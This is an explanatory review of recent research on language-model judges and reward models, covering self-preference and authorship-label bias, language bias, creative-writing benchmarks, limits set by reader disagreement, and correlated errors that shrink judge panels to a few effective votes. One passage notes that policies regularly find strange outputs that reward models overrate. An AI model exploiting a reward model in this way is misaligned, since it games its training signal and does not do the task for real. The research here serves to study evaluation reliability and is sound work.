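Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten recent models 200 ready-made sentences, each describing a possible event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then rated the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

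Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers therefore adjusted statistically for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was.

The result depends on which judges are included and whether the effect can differ between them. With all ten included, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. It was also no longer statistically significant with all ten judges when the effect was allowed to differ between them. The effect then varied a great deal, so some judges may favour themselves and others do the opposite, even though the average is near zero.

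Chae and colleagues treat the absence of self-preference as evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the perplexity explanation would also predict this result. That explanation concerns the wording of a text, and here every selection used sentences from the same pool, in shuffled order, so a judge would have little reason to find the wording of its own selection more predictable.

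Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with it. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then asked the judge to rate each one again separately, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection labelled as another model's, and the true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with unlabelled ratings, six of them both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

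The researchers repeated the test on research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Telling a judge who wrote a text can therefore change its verdict on the same text, which predictability cannot explain. But judges normally see no such labels, and the experiment does not show whether they identify the author without them.

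### Answers in English and other languages

If familiarity raises scores, judges should also favour languages that are common in their training text. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. A judge biased towards one language would be more accurate when the right answer was in that language.

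Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured answers in that language. A simple preference for whichever language was more common in training would not change with the language of the question.

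Perplexity accounted for only part of these preferences. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4. Squaring those figures shows that perplexity accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. After controlling for perplexity, Zhou and colleagues found that knowing the language helped to predict the verdict most for Yoruba and little for Chinese.

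This may exaggerate how much of the bias is separate from familiarity. The paper warns that its perplexity figures are noisy, partly because another model had to rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style before measurement. That noise makes language look more important than it is. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages. A model may split an unfamiliar Yoruba word into many fragments, and the later fragments can be easy to predict from the earlier ones even if the model has barely learned what the word means.

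Weak comprehension could also bias judges. Some judges were close to guessing on Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language. A judge that can't follow the Yoruba answer may choose the English one because that is the only one it can assess.

### Model styles in reward models

Reward models score answers rather than writing them or identifying their authors, but a model's style can still affect the scores. Malik and colleagues had found that reward models slightly favour text from their base model's family. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a broader pattern using five reward models and 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

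They measured how predictable each answer was to each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Since a clear and ordinary answer is predictable to all of them, they subtracted the median for the other nine:

relative familiarity to model m = predictability to m − median predictability to the other models

The study measured predictability per byte of text instead of per token, because the models split text into tokens differently. A high value means that an answer is unusually similar to what model m would write.

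The correlations between this measure and the reward were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models. Squared as before, these stronger correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards, compared with about 1% on average.

The reward models therefore appear to reward some models' styles and penalise others. The correlations are positive for some models and negative for others partly because of how the measure is defined, since an answer that is unusually predictable to Qwen must be less predictable to some other model. Fein and colleagues also did not control for answer quality, and even a fair reward model would show a positive correlation with a language model whose style resembles that of the better answers in the dataset.

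### Why adjusting for likelihood cannot show a cause

The 61% drop in the same-family effect is the best evidence for the familiarity explanation, but it could occur even if familiarity had no influence on the verdicts.

Suppose a developer trains a family of models to favour bullet points. The family's judge favours 60% of bulleted answers and 40% of plain ones, regardless of which model wrote them. The family's other models use bullets in 80% of their answers, and models outside the family use them in 30%. The judge will then favour 56% of answers from its own family and 46% of answers from outside it, a same-family preference of 10 percentage points.

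Now suppose that training taught the judge both to prefer bullets and to write with them, so that it also finds bulleted answers predictable and plain ones surprising. It would favour the same answers even if it found them all equally predictable. But adjusting for predictability would remove the entire 10 points, because answers from related models have no advantage among those that the judge finds equally predictable. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that familiarity explained the whole advantage.

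This concern is realistic because related models can share preferences as well as phrasing, just as reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. Such a model learns to write text that is predictable to the judge, but it also learns the judge's standards for a good answer.

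Quality causes a similar problem. Developers train models to produce good answers, so good answers may be more predictable to a model. Adjusting for predictability would then remove some of the judge's legitimate preference for quality. The 61% also comes from comparing coefficients across two logistic regressions, and adding a variable to such a regression can rescale the other coefficients. Awuni and colleagues accept these limits and call the figure descriptive. They suggest an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality fixed.

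Doing this by rewriting the answers would be risky, because a more predictable version may also be clearer. It would be safer to keep the answers the same and change the judge. A researcher could choose two writing styles, X and Y, that readers rate equally, then train one copy of an open model on a large amount of text in style X and another copy on the same amount in style Y, with the same topics in both. Each copy would learn only to predict the next token, without quality labels. The training text would include both good and bad answers, so that neither copy learned to associate its style with good work.

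Both copies would then judge the same new pairs, each with one answer in style X and one in style Y, in both orders. The effect of familiarity would be

P(X beats Y | copy trained on X) − P(X beats Y | copy trained on Y)

Both copies judge the same answers, so differences in quality cancel out, as does any preference for X or Y that the original model already had. A difference clearly above zero, repeated across several random seeds and pairs of styles, would show that exposure to a style makes a judge rate it more highly. If predictability is the reason, the difference should grow with the gap in perplexity between the two copies.

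Training a copy on style X may also lead it to write in style X, so self-recognition could again explain why it favours that style. The researcher could check this by asking each copy which answers it had written and by adding false authorship labels. If a copy favoured style X only after it began to identify such answers as its own, self-recognition would be the better explanation.

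## Creative writing, where no answer key exists

A short story has no answer key, so researchers test model judges on creative writing by comparing their verdicts with readers' preferences. If a verdict differs from those preferences, it may be wrong, or it may reflect a standard that other readers would share.

### Pairs with the errors taken out

In most preference datasets, some of the losing answers contain mistakes, and a judge can score well by spotting them. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to prevent this. It has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres from poetry to promotional writing. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. Automatic screening then removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

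Eleven hired annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, graded the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and good enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. The annotators first trained for eight hours, practising on 50 examples and discussing their disagreements. Two responses became a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

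The length matching is loose. English winners average 1,450 words and losers 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). A judge's preference for long or short texts could therefore still affect its score. The table shows pairwise accuracy, with averages in brackets.

| Type of judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score (four) | 47–63% (52%) | 51–56% (53%) |
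| Reward models that write out their reasoning first (three) | 57–82% (67%) | 50–73% (62%) |
| Prompted language models (fourteen) | 46–69% (55%) | 42–63% (52%) |

The score-only models average 52.7% over both languages, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. But one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, which would almost never happen by guessing. The average is also a little uncertain, because two of the other models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

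The paper's headline figure for models that reason first is 81.8%, but that is the best model's score in its better language. The average across all three models and both languages is about 64.5%. Reasoning alone can't explain the scores. Two of these reasoning models come from the same series and have 7 billion parameters each, yet one scored 81.8% in English and the other 56.8%. Among the prompted models, OpenAI's o3 reasons at length and scored 48.1%, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro does not and scored 68.7%.

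Accuracy also varies by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, and Ying and colleagues conclude that models have learned brittle rules for each genre instead of general principles of good writing. Some of this variation comes from small samples. The percentages imply about 25 English poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, and with so few, random guessing could easily score anywhere between 30% and 70%. One reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry seems to be two right out of 11.

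### No standard, or a different one

A judge that scores 50% may have no stable preference, or a stable preference that is mostly unrelated to the annotators'. Reversing the order of the two texts helps distinguish these cases, because a judge with a stable preference will pick the same text both times.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, did this with newer models. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. A judge that reverses its verdict is right once and wrong once, so those pairs contribute exactly 50%. If the judge never declares a tie, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

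(accuracy − 0.5 × share reversed) / (1 − share reversed)

The last column of the table gives this figure.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts reversed with the order | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
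| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |

The 2026 models in this test did not overturn the earlier result, but the test dates from June and leaves out models released since. It used 263 pairs, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

Low accuracy had different causes in different judges. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose texts by their position, so it had hardly any standard for judging them. Kimi K2.6 was consistent in 89% of pairs, but those verdicts matched the annotators' only 57% of the time. It had a stable preference that mostly differed from theirs, possibly a crude one such as a preference for longer texts. When Chen and colleagues added written criteria to the prompt, GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points and none of the other judges improved.

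The original benchmark offers a further sign that the models' standard differs from the annotators'. On roughly a hundred pairs of Chinese promotional texts, all fourteen prompted models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with an average of about 37%. The models may share a preference that runs against the annotators', although a bias towards one position could have the same effect if the texts the annotators preferred mostly appeared in the other.

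Post-training may have damaged some models' ability to judge creative writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models at successive stages of post-training which of two stories was more creative. Post-training barely increased their preference for predictable stories. But every post-trained version failed a basic competence check that the base models had passed, and some kept choosing the same answer position when the text was scrambled.

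The remaining possibility is that the labels record one panel's taste. Four people labelled the English pairs after training together on a rubric that marks predictable writing down, but many readers enjoy predictable romances. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two groups of readers who give weight to different features of a text. Literary critics fell mostly into one group, while writing students were split more evenly. Testing this possibility would require a second panel, without the training, to label the same pairs. Ying and colleagues had bilingual experts check a sample for consistent scoring across the two languages, but that tests how people applied the rubric, not whether outsiders would agree with it.

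### Learning what Reddit likes

A judge model can learn a community's taste in fiction if it trains on enough of that community's choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more upvotes as the winner.

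Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the story pairs heavily. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner needed clearly more than the loser. The winner also had to be the later post, so that extra time on the site could not explain its lead. The researchers then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. That left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

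A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models, did so in 73%, and a prompted Llama of the same size in 58%. The prompted models had a fair chance to predict the right audience's preferences, because the researchers tried several prompts, including some that asked which story Reddit users would upvote, and kept the best one for each model family. Writing out reasons lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

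*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why training beats instructions. It compares models trained on whole texts with models given only each text's scores on a long list of written criteria. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the criteria captured 61% to 85% of the preference that the whole-text models could predict, compared with at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law. Some of what readers like seems hard to put into a rubric, which would fit the small effect of criteria in LongJudgeBench.

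The LitBench models still learned Reddit's standard. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and noticed that winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They warn that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons.

To test whether the reward model's preferences match those of other readers, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. 46 crowd-workers from the US and UK compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people reading each pair. They chose the story the model rated higher 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted their choices no better than chance. So part of what the reward model learned from Reddit applies to other readers and to machine-written stories, but only a small part, given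 that each pair was the best and worst of 64 by the model's own ranking.

The Reddit figure has not changed much in more recent work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Reward models without that specialised training do worse. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six public ones scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench.

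Predicting votes on existing stories is also a different skill from guiding a model that writes them. Raychev and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter judge as a gold model and trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts. Judges that reasoned before answering copied it more accurately at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained on preferences from judges that only answered "A" or "B" reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In one comparison, the policy trained with a reasoning judge climbed to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other policy reached 961. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as answer format, so reasoning may not be the cause.

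### How accurate could a judge be?

Readers disagree about stories, and that limits how well any judge can predict them. Suppose that each label records one random reader's choice, and let m be the share of readers who prefer the more popular text in a pair. The best possible judge always picks the more popular text, so its accuracy is the average of m over all the pairs. Two random readers agree with each other less often than that, with probability

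m² + (1 − m)²

If readers split 80 to 20 on every pair of pieces, the best possible judge agrees with a random reader 80% of the time, but two random readers agree with each other only 68% of the time.

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for this limit in everyday use. They collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in which users had asked for something creative or practical that didn't depend on technical accuracy. When two annotators reread 50 of them, they found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases. Seven reward models averaged between 60% and 69% on these comparisons, while their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59% to 84%. One model scored almost 13 points higher than another on RewardBench 2 but did no better on these comparisons.

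Jia and colleagues link the 70% barrier to earlier datasets in which people agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time. But agreement between people is not the same as the ceiling. If people agree 70% of the time and every pair is equally contested, the best judge could reach 82%. If instead 40% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly, it could reach only 70%. A reward model at 69% might therefore be nearly perfect or 13 points short, and the agreement figures come from other datasets anyway. The ceiling for LitBench is just as unclear. An upvote total pools many readers, which should raise the ceiling, but it also reflects who happened to see the story. (And where a group's preferences run in a circle, even a complete record of them gives no single ranking.)

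One way round the ceiling is to tell the judge whose taste to apply. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair and suggest criteria that would favour one response or the other. A small model trained to choose according to given criteria then picked the favoured response about 97% of the time. But GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria, so the small model only had to match a justification to its response, which is far easier than guessing what a stranger will like. The results do show that a ranking can depend heavily on the criteria. Among twelve chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 came first for readers who want depth and last for readers who want concision, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse.

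*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement directly by asking 25 people about every item, which produced 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 verdicts on pairs. The prompts were open-ended, such as "Write a metaphor about time". (The paper is mostly about how similar models' answers are. For this prompt, answers from 25 models fell mainly into two clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.) The researchers compared the average human rating with the scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with how predictable each response was to 56 language models.

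All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated when several answers are equally good, so training may push a policy towards one of them even though readers would see no reason to prefer it.

Some of that drop would happen with any judge. If a judge's random errors are as large as the spread in quality among the responses, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. If the spread is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. The human average is also less precise where raters disagree, which lowers the correlation further. The finding is still a practical warning, because strong models increasingly produce answers that are close in quality, and a judge has to tell them apart.

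### Testing for a taste that communities share

If communities share a standard for good writing, a judge trained on one community's choices should predict another's. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested this on jokes with three audiences: Reddit voters, raters hired through Scale AI, and visitors to the Humor Arena site. They had a language model compare each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and used a simple regression to find which features each audience favored.

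| Trained on | Reddit test | Scale AI test | Humor Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Training on the paid raters' preferences worked quite well for predicting Reddit's votes, but training on Reddit's votes was almost useless for predicting the raters' preferences. As with Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, this asymmetry more likely comes from dataset quirks or differences between the test sets than from a simple difference in taste.

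These figures lack a comparison with how well the audiences predict each other. To get it, both communities have to judge the same pairs. Suppose that they are a science fiction forum and the readers of a literary magazine. Researchers would need three numbers, all measured against the choices of one half of the magazine's readers:

1. how often the majority of the other half makes the same choice
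2. how often the majority of an equally large group from the forum does
3. how often a judge trained only on the forum's choices does

Suppose the first number is 85% and the second is 70%. Differences in taste between the communities then account for the 15-point gap, and their shared taste accounts for the 20 points above chance. If the judge scores 68%, it has learned nearly all of the shared taste. If it scores 55%, it has missed most of it and learned something narrower from its training labels. If the forum's readers also reach 85%, the two communities show no sign of separate tastes on these stories, whatever the judge scores.

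A judge could even exceed the 70%, because a reward model trained on thousands of choices averages out the whims of individual readers, while those whims still affect the verdict of a group of ten or so. The groups of readers therefore need to be large, or the researchers need to correct for their size.

The LitBench experiment with crowd-workers has only the third number, 57%. Reddit's readers didn't vote on the same machine-written stories, so we can't tell whether the reward model failed to learn a shared taste or there was little shared taste to learn. Spangher and colleagues have since collected fiction labels from several sources, including story upvotes, magazine picks, awards and book deals. These labels could be used to train the judges for a better test, but people from each community would still have to rate the same stories.

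Reddit users and American crowd-workers read many of the same things, so any taste they share might just be that of English-speaking internet users. If readers with little shared culture had the same preferences, and differences in translation quality didn't explain the result, that would be much better evidence for a standard that doesn't depend on who supplied the labels.

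## Whether agreement between judges shows a shared standard

Agreement between readers from different cultures would be evidence for a shared standard, and the same may be true of learned judges. Judges built by different companies agree on many verdicts, including some about outputs that no answer key covers. Perhaps they all apply one standard that doesn't depend on their training data.

### What the argument assumes

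Of the three things a fixed standard could mean, this argument supports a ranking that well-trained judges converge on. It has three premises:

1. Separately trained judges agree much more often than chance.
2. The judges have nothing relevant in common except the outputs they read.
3. The property of the outputs that they respond to is quality.

According to the first two premises, something in the outputs causes the judges to agree. The argument still needs the third premise, because judges with nothing else in common could also agree if they all preferred the longer answer.

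Agreement between judges is much stronger evidence that a verdict is right if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are then right 51.2% of the time and all wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is right in 98.5% of cases. If the three always make the same mistakes, every verdict is unanimous and only 80% are right.

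The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, generalises the first case. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as their number grows. Because the theorem assumes there is a right answer, it can be used to estimate how far to trust a panel on a mathematics problem, but not to establish that one of two poems is better.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

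A much broader version of the argument covers everything that neural networks learn. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as networks improve, their representations grow more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The paper's explanation is that pictures and text both reflect the same world, so any model that gets good enough at predicting either will represent that world in much the same way.

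Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of models' representations mainly by comparing neighbours. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse closest to ten other photographs, and a language model places the lighthouse's caption closest to ten other captions. If four of those captions belong to four of those photographs, the overlap for that item is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks overlapped more with each other. Better language models also overlapped more with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that a model with many tasks to solve has fewer workable representations to choose from, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

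Several papers from 2026 dispute how much of this is true. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. Gröger et al. corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which picture, measuring the resulting chance scores, and counting only the amount by which the real scores exceeded them.

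After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The correlation between one measure of it and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. So capable models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree on the distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis asserts the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence is of a weak kind. However, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence for the hypothesis in models that predict how an environment will change, although the models' architecture limited the effect.

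Other critics accept that the representations are similar but dispute what this shows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls it unmotivated to infer an underlying platonic reality from similar representations. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence fits a weaker claim equally well: models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute the similarity to shared constraints, including training data and objectives. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart learns different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has a better model of the world.

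### Why agreement about facts need not extend to values

Even if two reward models' representations converged completely, their verdicts could still differ, because the models can weight the same features differently. Suppose an ornate story has 3 units of ornament and 1 of clarity, and a spare story has 1 of ornament and 3 of clarity. A judge that gives ornament a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1 scores the ornate story 7 and the spare one 5. A judge that measures the same features but reverses the weights scores the ornate story 5 and the spare one 7.

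Training pushes models toward the same facts. A model that predicts that water runs uphill will predict text and video badly, whoever trains it, and training will correct it. A model's rankings of stories are corrected by labels, which differ between labellers. Two models could learn exactly the same facts about taste, including that one publisher's editors like ornate prose and another's don't, but those facts would not determine whose taste to apply. Judges trained on any group's labels should still converge on a preference that nearly everybody has, such as for clear directions over muddled ones, because that preference is a fact about people.

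The two characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, argue over whether training data can determine what a network learns. Simplicia, the optimist, points to networks that are trained on some of the sums in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face) and then get the rest right, though networks with slightly different designs use different methods. She also cites two sets of word representations, made with different software from different text. The two sets look unrelated, but they look almost the same when each word is described by its similarity to a few shared reference words.

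Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that messier tasks, unlike well-posed mathematical problems, don't have a single solution. He argues that a network trained on a messier task will do well on familiar inputs but behave strangely on unfamiliar ones, which becomes dangerous when something optimises against it. He also objects that all his opponent's evidence is about what is the case rather than what ought to be.

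Simplicia's word example shows that a messy task can have a stable solution. But both sets of representations came from English text, so it shows convergence only among models trained on the same language, and the argument for a fixed standard requires convergence among models trained on different material. Her other evidence has the same gap. She notes that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, but a preference shared by all the labellers would not cancel out as random labels do.

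A related argument in AI alignment is that the ability to judge outputs generalises further than the ability to produce them. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model can learn a lot about them before it is trained as a judge. Turning such a model into a reward model requires only a small extra layer. A judge can also be cautious by giving a low score when it is uncertain.

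These are good reasons to expect a judge to cope with unfamiliar outputs better than the model that writes them, but the judge could still fail badly. Ordinary reward models don't score such outputs cautiously, since policies regularly find strange outputs that the reward models overrate. The argument also assumes a settled definition of good, which a proof checker has but a judge of short stories lacks, having only examples of what some readers liked.

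People can also agree when there is no correct answer to discover. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a theory by the philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says 1, but without a common unit, they can't compare the numbers to find out who would enjoy it more. Alice gets the cookie because Bob happens to be in a generous mood. On this view, their agreement is a convention that both accept, and the outcome could easily have been different. Agreement between judges might also be a convention. If most developers reward answers with headings and bullet points, most judges will prefer them, and users may be content with that, but judges could have come to prefer another style if developers had rewarded it.

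### Models that make the same mistakes

The second premise, that judges have nothing relevant in common, is the easiest to test. If it were true, models would rarely make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

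The random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But plausible wrong answers can't easily explain why the most extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Outsiders therefore can't always tell how separate the training of different companies' models was.

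Shared mistakes affect the grades when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade the other models by comparing those models' answers with their own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### How nine judges become two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. By that standard, each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

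Kohli coded each judge's errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, then computed the correlation between every pair of judges. The average correlation was 0.391. If two judges are each wrong 32% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 10% of the items. With a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on about 19%.

The next step compares the panel with an imaginary panel of independent judges. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of φ, the average of their errors has the variance

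σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

while n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The formula gives 9 if the correlation is 0, and 1 if the correlation is 1. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, much better than their overall record, so agreement did carry information. But all nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

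Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth between four and six independent votes, and suggests that the problem is specific to language models. This comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer for each item as the most common of a hundred human labels, so a mistake that most people made could not count as a mistake. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the same hundred.

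Two other studies used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had judges choose between better and worse answers from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
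| Kohli, original RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that the auditor in a fact-checking system was no more independent of the original judge when it came from another model family.

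GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. With an error rate of 8%, the correlation of 0.56 between their errors means that when one of them is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. The frontier models' errors hardly correlated with those of the small open models (0.07). Both kinds of model learn from a lot of web text, so shared web text alone doesn't seem to produce the same mistakes. Reinforcement learning on judging didn't explain the frontier models' similarity either, since it slightly reduced the correlation when tried on small models. The researchers did not identify the cause.

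The effective number describes how much the panel's average error would vary. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. It matters when deciding whether one system beats another. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system's lead was statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

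### Shared mistakes or wrong labels

All these studies count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with a label. If the label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the researchers will record the judges' agreement on the correct answer as a shared mistake.

A few wrong labels could make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a set are mislabelled, and two strong judges each make real mistakes on 4% of the pairs, independently of each other. Each judge would appear to be right 91.4% of the time, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.51, which is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three strongest models. The apparent errors of a small model that seemed right 66% of the time would correlate at only about 0.12 with those of either judge, because most of them would be real mistakes rather than the result of wrong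 labels.

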